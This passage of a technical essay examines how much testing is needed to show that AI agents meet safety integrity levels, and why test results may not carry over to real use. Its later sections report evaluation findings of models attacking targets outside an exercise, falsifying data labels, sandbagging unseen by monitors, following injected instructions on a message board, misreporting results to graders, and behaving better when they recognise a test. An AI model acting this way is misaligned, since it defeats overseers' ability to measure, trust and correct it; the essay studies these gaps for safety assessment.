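For the upper limit of SIL 4, one failure raises the testing required at 95% confidence from 30,000 demands to about 47,000, or from 3 × 10⁸ hours to 4.7 × 10⁸. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports the same pattern for control policies that learn by trial and error. Showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 test episodes with no failures, 77 with one and 306 with ten.

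These totals hold only if nobody changes the system, but a regulator is unlikely to license a reactor whose software has a known fault. Littlewood and Wright object to rerunning the original test from the start after a repair, because this ignores the earlier failure. Anyone who repeats a test often enough will eventually pass it, even without repairing anything. Under their alternative, software that fails on the 1,000th demand must handle another 5,635 demands without failure after the repair, while software that fails at the end of the first test needs only 2,033 more.

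Their calculation assumes that the repair did not make the program worse. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, so the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests since the last change. The argument is at least as strong for learned models, because retraining a network to remove one mistake also changes parameters that its other behaviour depends on.

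### Butler and Finelli's argument that testing is infeasible

The best-known argument against proving very high reliability by testing comes from two NASA researchers. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is then 10¹⁰ hours. They calculated how long engineers would have to wait, on average, for the first failure:

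| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A verdict based on a single failure also has a large risk of being wrong. In their example, keeping the risks of error small meant testing until three failures occurred, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant flight computers were very expensive.

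Predicting reliability from the debugging record would still take too long for the flight computer. Each time a program fails, developers repair it, and it usually runs longer before the next failure. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this trend and extends it to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over five repairs, or by a factor of about four per repair on the fitted curve. The flight computer handles ten inputs a second, so it needs a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The curve reaches that value after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, this wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

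Even this assumes that progress continues at a steady pace. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns in the test data of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. This happens because faults that often cause failures show up early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one reduces the failure rate by less. In data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

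*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method that avoids the extrapolation. Testers draw random inputs and record the failures they find. After each input, they update an upper limit on the chance that the next one will cause an unsafe failure they have not seen before, and they stop when the limit is low enough. This is useful when the developers can guard against known failures, but it does not reduce the number of failure-free tests needed. If no failure has appeared, every possible failure is still unseen, so the limit applies to p itself and the testers still need about 3/p tests to stop at 95% confidence.

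### Versions that fail together

Airlines and power stations get high reliability from hardware by duplicating it, and developers can try the same with software. Butler and Finelli examined a design in which separate teams write three versions of a program from one specification, and the system outputs the majority answer. The system errs only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, the probability of this is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, so feasible tests of each version would seem to establish a system reliability that nobody could test directly.

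The hourly figure depends on independence, without which it could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻². Testing cannot establish independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours, so that independence predicts joint failures at a rate of the order of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Suppose also that the true rate is 10⁻⁷ because all the teams misread the same clause. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would then believe the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

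In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini add that even programs written by teams with no contact will tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Language models also seem to find the same cases difficult, as they did in the replicated incidents. A developer who has three models vote on each action therefore has to test the voting system as a whole.

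### An even chance of another clean run

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a long clean run implies about the future. They took a Bayesian approach, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate λ and revises it in the light of the test. Suppose the assessor starts by treating every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the belief in each value is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over these beliefs gives

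P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An assessor would need to see 10⁹ failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of another 10⁹.

This is consistent with the rule of three. After 3 × 10⁸ clean hours, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, yet the probability that the next 10⁸ hours will also be clean is only 75%. The difference matters for an agent with many users, because a million 15-minute tasks a day add up to 3 × 10⁸ hours in a little over three years. An agent that had just passed a SIL 4 test would have an even chance of at least one dangerous failure in that time.

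Littlewood and Wright argue that safety requirements should be stated in this form, as the chance of completing a given amount of future use without failure. After 4,602 failure-free demands, the chance of completing the next 1,000 without failure is 82%. A single failure also adds more testing under such a requirement, because it at least doubles the total number of demands, to more than 9,200.

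An assessor who starts with a favourable belief needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor wants to conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have put the chance at about 46% before the test, and would need other evidence to justify that figure.

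Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stand by their basic message but report that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The amount of testing therefore matters less than before, and doubts about the test equipment and the oracle matter more. They also say they set no fixed limit beyond which nobody can validate software, although other writers had credited them with one, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They say that what testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can pay for.

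### Agents that developers can copy

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception to their own conclusion. If a system receives K inputs per hour, and testing one input takes R hours, the expected time until the first failure in testing is

D = R × K × t / P

where P is the permitted probability of failure in a mission of t hours. A system that rarely has to act needs fewer tests for the same reliability over time. With a tenth of a second per test and the same target as before, the expected time is 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second, 32 years at one an hour and 16 days at one a month. They concluded that testers can measure extreme reliability in a very slow system if they can test it quickly. They set the case aside because flight control is fast, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and because someone has to judge every output.

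Some software agents fit the exception well. Suppose an agent's only safety function is to refuse commands that would wipe a live database, and such a command arrives once a year. In service, 30,000 demands would take 30,000 years. If each test takes one minute to set up, run and judge, one copy of the agent can complete them in three weeks, and ten copies in about two days. The upper limit of SIL 4 on the demand scale could therefore be demonstrated on a modest budget. Littlewood reports that conventional protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, went through a test of this size decades ago, but the tests did not represent real demands well enough to support a direct claim.

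An agent that works all day has no long gaps between demands to shorten its testing, but its developer can test many copies in parallel. Ten thousand copies would accumulate the 3 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 4 in 30,000 hours, or about 3.4 years. Butler and Finelli's table gives 114 years for the same number of copies, mainly because their flight computer had to fail 100 times less often than the upper limit of SIL 4 allows. Developers already run agents on this scale for training. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes up to 10,000 isolated test environments running at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a system that lets a single job request about 32,000, enough to finish the SIL 4 test in roughly a year.

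Running many copies of an agent helps only if they do different work. Ten thousand identical agents on the same task mostly repeat one test, so each run needs a new task drawn from the operational profile. At 15 minutes a task, 3 × 10⁸ hours of testing is 1.2 billion tasks, and each result must be judged. If people spent one minute on each, judging them would take about 10,000 person-years. A script that compares the database before and after each task would be much faster, but even automatic checking can take up most of the testing time. Ashmore's control program could run about a million times a second on its own, but only 320 times a second when the oracle checked its output.

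The amount of testing needed also depends on whether an agent keeps its progress when it retries. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an agent at each step ten times, and it fails every time. They want to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in use. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 clean results support this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support it for only ten attempts. When the chance p of passing each step is small, the chance of completing the task within B attempts is about Bp⁴ in the first case and (Bp)⁴/24 in the second, which grows much faster with B. An agent that saves files and notes between attempts is closer to the second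 case.

The table below shows how much it would cost to demonstrate each hourly level for a software agent at 95% confidence. It assumes an illustrative price of $1 per agent-hour, which covers the model, the test environment and an automatic oracle.

| Level | 15-minute tasks | Time with 10,000 copies | Cost at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1.2 billion | 3.4 years | $300 million |
| SIL 3 | 120 million | 4 months | $30 million |
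| SIL 2 | 12 million | 12.5 days | $3 million |
| SIL 1 | 1.2 million | 30 hours | $300,000 |

On these assumptions, none of the four levels on the demand scale is too expensive to test for, provided that each test is short. On the hourly scale, many companies could afford to test for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and a large developer could afford to test for SIL 3. SIL 4 is impractical for nearly everyone, since developers would probably replace the model before a 3.4-year test ended, and the new version would need its own test. Running more copies at once would shorten the test but not reduce its cost. The lower limit of the SIL 4 band, 10⁻⁹ per hour, would require ten times as much testing.

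Physical agents are much harder to test this way because each copy is a machine that runs in real time. A company with 100 driverless warehouse trucks running day and night could collect the hours needed for SIL 1 in about four months. SIL 2 would take more than three years and SIL 3 more than thirty, unless a simulator could replace the warehouse.

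## Can rare failures be estimated without waiting for them?

Testers who record only whether each run passed or failed discard most of what they could have learned. When the driverless warehouse truck stops for a person, its network may have been 99% sure of the person or only 51% sure, and the second case was nearly an accident. By recording that score, engineers learn something from every run, even if the truck never hits anyone. They can then fit a curve to the scores and estimate how often a score will be low enough to cause a failure. A few thousand runs might replace the years of driving that direct testing needs.

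### From near misses to a probability

RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, applies this idea to networks that classify images. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, wanted to know how often a random disturbance, such as a scratch on the lens, would make a network confidently wrong. Their method works on one image at a time:

1. Make about 1,000 copies of the image, each with random changes to its pixels that stay below a set size.
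2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Use the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to extreme values, to check whether these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.
4. If they don't, replace each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, choosing λ to bring the scores as close to normal as possible, and test again. This is the Box–Cox transformation. If the scores still fail the test, RoMA gives no answer.
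5. Count the standard deviations between the average score and the failure line, and look up how much of a normal curve lies beyond that point.

In one example with 10,000 copies, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. Levy and Katz set the failure threshold at 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About 4% of a normal curve lies above that threshold, so roughly one disturbance in 25 should cause a confident error.

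Without the transformation, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images gave normally distributed scores. Even with it, RoMA returned no result for 18% of queries in one experiment and about 10% in another. An assessor can't assume that the images without a result are as safe as the rest.

A second tool, gRoMA, extends the result from single images to a whole category. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, ran RoMA around 100 images in each of ten categories and averaged the scores, which came to between 99.52% and 99.91%. To limit how far such an average could be from the true one, they used Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between a and b, the chance that their average exceeds the true average by t or more is at most

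exp(−2nt² / (b − a)²)

A robustness score must lie between 0 and 1. With that range, 100 images and an error of five percentage points, the formula gives an error probability of 61%, which is nearly useless as a guarantee. Levy and colleagues report error probabilities below 0.16% because they used a much narrower range, five standard deviations either side of the measured scores. Using that range assumes that no image outside the sample scores far worse than the 100 in it, but a safety assessor needs to find out whether any do.

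The scores also leave out mistakes on undisturbed images. gRoMA examines only images that the network classifies correctly, and this network misclassified 6.3% of its undisturbed test images. If the truck's network always missed a person crouching beside a shiny pallet, that failure would not lower its score.

### A certificate in two stages

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators use these tools to certify AI systems in two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. Then the developer runs gRoMA, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure probability is within the limit. Levy and Perl compare the first stage to assigning a SIL, which also comes before design. The tools need no access to the network's internals, so an outside body could repeat the test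 against the same published values. Any material update to the system requires a new certificate.

If the scores are not normal, the developer can narrow the range of disturbances until the scores are normal or, if the range is small enough, count every case. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the stated range.

The case study concerns a car's automatic emergency brake, which relies on a network to detect pedestrians. Levy and Perl set the limit at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the target for aircraft systems. They divide the risk among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, and require that

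Σ ω · P(failure given the disturbance) ≤ 10⁻⁹

where ω is how often the car meets each disturbance. This is a worked plan: they ran no braking network and measured no failure rate, and they leave validation on a real system to future work.

Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance the sample size for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. For scores between 0 and 1, it is ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Direct testing needs 4.6 × 10⁹ failure-free runs for the same claim, which is 500 million times fewer. They concede that the inequality is "notoriously conservative". gRoMA also measures failures per disturbed image, while the limit is per hour, and a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 in an hour.

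The evidence that RoMA is accurate comes from failure rates much higher than 10⁻⁹. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares it with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the whole input space into regions and adds up the unsafe ones. The two methods agreed to within one percentage point on six small artificial networks, but those networks failed on 11% to 95% of inputs. Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours on any of the five 300-neuron networks tried from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, so RoMA's results on them could not be checked against an exact figure, although Levy and Perl's summary suggests that the comparison included them. An error of one percentage point matters little when half of all inputs fail, but it is ten million times larger than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

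The first stage does not depend on any of this. An authority could set the acceptable failure probability and then ask for ordinary failure-free testing.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A language model may refuse the same harmful request 999 times and comply once. Each prompt therefore has a probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if it has not done so yet, and this probability can also be measured. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability. The paper uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more prompts than were tested.

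They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the theory suggests that for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits this straight line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of n prompts, it finds where the line reaches a share of 1/n and converts that score back into a probability.

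The main test used 100,000 model-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It compared forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts with what happened on much larger sets. It also compared the method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with fitting a log-normal curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

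| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts whose probability exceeds a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, forecast from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. This can help a developer decide whether to look harder for a problem. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and a SIL band is only a factor of ten wide.

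Jones and colleagues concede that they forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the evaluation set, and that they drew both sets of prompts from the same source. The forecasts also depend heavily on which prompts are in the evaluation set.

The forecasts did worse in a later test on real prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) took user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of 2,050 prompts, a set only about eight times larger.

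They trace such errors to chance variation in the sample, to tails that bend away from a straight line, and to rare kinds of prompt that the sample lacks. They propose retraining the model until the forecast fits it. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. However, the training needs scores from a set as large as the deployment it simulates. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer.

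### A curve that fits at 10⁻³ and fails at 10⁻⁷

Invented numbers for the database agent illustrate the same difficulty. Testers score each task by how close the agent came to an unapproved deletion, measured in standard deviations above the average, and a deletion happens at 5.2. In their tests, 1% of scores exceed 2.33 and 0.1% exceed 3.09. A normal curve, an exponential tail and a power law all fit both points exactly.

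| Score exceeded | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| 3.09 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 3.72 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4.26 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5.20 (deletion) | 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The values in the last row differ by up to a factor of 150. If a task takes 15 minutes, the normal curve puts the agent in SIL 2, the exponential tail puts it in SIL 1, and the power law puts it outside every level. More testing would not quickly show which curve is right. In 10,000 tasks, the three curves predict an average of 1, 1.5 and 2.2 scores above 3.72, which are too close to tell apart.

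A normality test doesn't remove the problem, because 1,000 scores contain almost no information about events rarer than one in 1,000. A sample can therefore pass the test whatever the shape of the distribution's far tail. This applies to the Anderson–Darling test, which Levy and Katz say guarantees that RoMA never treats an abnormal distribution as normal.

A worse problem is that the forecast can be wrong even when the curve is right for the measured scores. Suppose the normal curve is correct for ordinary tasks, but one task in 100,000 involves a test suite connected to the live database, and the agent always runs it. The true failure probability is then about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the forecast. A sample of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing no such task, in which case nothing in its scores would reveal the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum point out more generally that no forecaster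 can predict the scores of rare inputs from common inputs that carry little information about them. Levy and Perl concede that RoMA has the same weakness and will certify an unsafe system if random sampling misses a narrow but catastrophic region.

### Making failures common on purpose

Importance sampling avoids fitting a tail. Testers make dangerous situations much more frequent than they are in real use, count the failures, and give each one less weight to compensate. If P(x) is the operational profile and the testers present situation x with probability Q(x), the estimate from n runs is

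p ≈ (1/n) Σ f(x) · P(x) / Q(x)

where f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one encounter in 20,000 in a simulated warehouse involves a crouching person, and the truck fails to stop for one crouching person in ten. The true failure probability is then 5 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter. The testers run 1,000 encounters and put a crouching person in half of them, so they see about 50 failures. Each counts as (1/20,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/10,000 of a failure, and the estimate is 50 × (1/10,000) ÷ 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁶. Seeing 50 failures at the natural rate would take about ten million encounters.

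The saving depends on knowing which encounters are likely to cause failures. If the truck also misses everyone who carries a ladder, and such people make up one encounter in 100,000, the true probability is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The 500 ordinary encounters in the simulation have a 0.5% chance of including a ladder, so the testers will almost certainly report 5 × 10⁻⁶, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. If a ladder did turn up, that single failure would carry a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to about 2 × 10⁻³.

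Testers of language models can change the model instead of the situation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to give it. They could estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct testing.

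However, each estimate applies only to one exact prompt. When each request was reworded in 25 ways, the most harmful rewording of one request raised the estimate for the model Phi-4 from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only single replies, not agents that work through many steps.

A computer can also search for the dangerous situations. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and let an algorithm shift the testing towards variants that had caused errors. This took up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. It worked because the errors clustered. On one problem, for example, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. But the algorithm learns only from failures it has already found. Kim and colleagues left out combinations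 of model and problem that produced too few failures, and an agent good enough for a high SIL would also produce too few.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. To study excessively long replies, they keep the prompts that produced the longest ones, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach an event with a probability of 10⁻⁴. They needed as few as 200 runs, and the method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals. The method suits reply length because length increases gradually, but an agent may give no measurable warning before it deletes a database. The prompts were also artificial strings of word fragments, and Eshra and colleagues say the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often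 the behaviour occurs in real use.

Forecasts can be far off even when they don't use a fitted tail or altered sampling. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. For one behaviour in GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2. They attribute most of that 21-fold error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

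## Why might test results not carry over to real use?

Suppose a supplier has logged 10⁸ hours of an operating system running without a failure of one safety function. SIL 3 requires about 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours at 95% confidence, so the supplier asks an assessor to accept the system as "proven in use", based on its past record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe such a request and explain why it generally fails. The calculation is valid only if the program stays the same, future inputs arrive with the same frequencies as past ones, every run is independent of earlier runs and equally likely to fail, and someone has noticed every failure.

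An operating system hardly ever meets these conditions. One run lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything that arrives in between, including the timing. The same sequence almost never occurs twice, so even 10⁸ hours of operation cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Ladkin and Littlewood see no way to show that future use will draw on that same fraction. Each condition is similarly hard for learned agents to meet, and language models add a new problem because they can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

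### Updates to the model and its instructions

When Anthropic upgraded Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the new model did better in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. In tests of agent behaviour without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Even if Opus 5 had consistently refused those requests in testing, that would have been poor evidence that Opus 5.5 would do the same.

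Different versions of a model can also share the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones launched.

Test results depend on the instructions a company gives an agent as well as on the model. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The instructions are therefore part of what is being tested, and their effect on one model does not predict their effect on the next.

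With an ordinary program, engineers can trace which parts a change affects and retest only those. A new system prompt, like retraining, could affect any task, so the cautious choice is again to restart the count. A change to one tool might justify retesting only the tasks that can use it. A SIL 2 test on the hourly scale takes 12.5 days and, at the prices assumed earlier, costs $3 million. A developer who revised the prompt every two weeks would be testing almost continuously, at $78 million a year.

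### Small differences in the inputs

Ladkin and Littlewood explain why a service record may not carry over to a new use even when the distribution of inputs is similar. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode it stops doing its normal job. Suppose that combination never appears in the service record, but a new customer's equipment sends it occasionally. The software will then fail occasionally, even though the two distributions differ only at that point.

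A program's behavior can also depend on things that nobody counts as inputs. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

Ordinary wording can have this kind of effect on a language model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. A tester who always used the explicit wording would measure an attack rate of 0.4%. If one customer in ten left out that instruction, the average rate in use would be about 1.6%, four times as high.

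Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found a smaller effect of the same kind. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a research task, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

### Long tasks and other agents

The mathematics still applies to a program that keeps a memory during a run, provided that the program returns to a defined starting state before the next run. Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything between one reset and the next as a single input. If the database agent starts a 50-action task with an empty memory and a restored database, the task is therefore one trial, not 50. If the agent keeps its notes for a month, all its work that month counts as one trial.

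Tests on short tasks can miss failures that occur only in longer ones. Suppose testers run 600 tasks of 50 actions each without a dangerous failure. If the 30,000 actions were independent, the testers could claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per action, and so below about 5% for a task of 500 actions. But if the agent shortens its record of the conversation after 200 actions, a point none of the tests reached, and this drops the rule about getting approval one time in five, then a fifth of the 500-action tasks would continue without the rule.

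Testers also tend to run each agent alone, while deployed agents may share inboxes, code repositories and websites. OpenAI gave a browsing agent access to a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI's staff had also noticed contact between agents working for the same user in the same coding tool during internal testing, but OpenAI says its measurements do not cover this.

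If agents influence one another, their failures may come in clusters. Suppose 1,000 agents each do one task per round, and each fails in one task in 1,000. If they fail independently, a test of 500 rounds, or 500,000 tasks, will produce about 500 failures. If they always fail together, the average failure rate is the same, but there is a 61% chance that the test will produce no failures. The failure rate can also change when another company releases a new agent, even if the tested agent stays the same.

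### Failures that the judge misses

Let s be the share of dangerous failures that the oracle catches. A task then produces a recorded failure with probability s × p, and n tests with no recorded failure limit that product to about 3/n at 95% confidence. The limit on the true failure probability is therefore

p < 3 / (s × n)

| Share of dangerous failures caught | Limit on p after 30,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for p below 10⁻⁴ |
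|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 60,000 |
| 10% | 10⁻³ | 300,000 |
| 0% | none | no number is enough |

A judge that misses half of the failures doubles the limit on the failure rate, but only if it misses them at random. Suppose half of the database agent's dangerous failures delete records and half overwrite them with wrong values. A script that only counts rows catches the deletions but misses all the overwriting. After 30,000 clean tests, the company can claim that deletions occur in fewer than one task in 10,000, but it has learned nothing about overwriting, which could happen in one task in ten.

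Testers can estimate s, the share of failures the judge catches, by planting known failures. If the judge catches 50 out of 100, s could plausibly be as low as 40%, which multiplies the limit by 2.5. The estimate covers only the kinds of failure that the testers thought to plant.

The test environment can also hide a failure. An agent may send a command that would wipe a live database, but the command stops with a permission error because the test account has fewer rights than the real one. The database stays intact and the test script records a pass. Ladkin and Littlewood require testers to find and count these masked failures too.

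False alarms do a different kind of harm, because people learn to dismiss alarms. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running a cheating benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The automatic graders flagged some runs, but the model's explanations made the flags look like bugs in the graders. Closer inspection showed that the flags were correct, because the model had reported numbers that differed from those in its code.

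Judges that read a model's written reasoning can also miss misbehaviour. OpenAI found less incriminating material in Astra's reasoning than in its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the specialised monitors noticing.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can tell test inputs from real ones even if nobody intended them to, whereas a conventional program treats both the same unless someone has written code to detect the test. Researchers call this ability in models evaluation awareness, and it undermines a test if the model also behaves differently as a result.

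Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves safely in those. Only the other (1 − r) × n tests provide evidence about real use, so if the model recognises half of its tests, the limit on p doubles, as it does when a judge misses half of the failures. If the model recognises every test, the results place no limit on p. *The Evaluation Differential*, a 2026 paper on this gap, proves that test scores alone cannot show how much behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use.

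Researchers measure whether models recognize tests by asking them to label transcripts, reading their reasoning, or examining their internal activations. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), models estimated whether transcripts came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and leading closed models also scored well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the activations of all six models it examined separated test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7.

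How often a model mentions a test in its reasoning varies widely with the setting, as the rates reported by Apollo and OpenAI show:

| Setting | Model | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| The same tests, very high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| The same tests, very high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
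| Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The same replayed tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The original coding traffic | Several models | 0.76% |

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, given this awareness and the short time for testing. Other tests produce far fewer such remarks. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), the rate of these remarks stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

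These rates are lower limits, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also uses tools that read a model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 and three earlier models. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge connected signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for the earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

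Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models, and the models' answers changed little or not at all. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to take misaligned actions in some of the scenarios designed to elicit them.

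The largest effect reported in 2026 comes from a small experiment by peralice, who added one line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test could understate its cheating about fivefold, and a correction based on Fable 5.1 would be too small.

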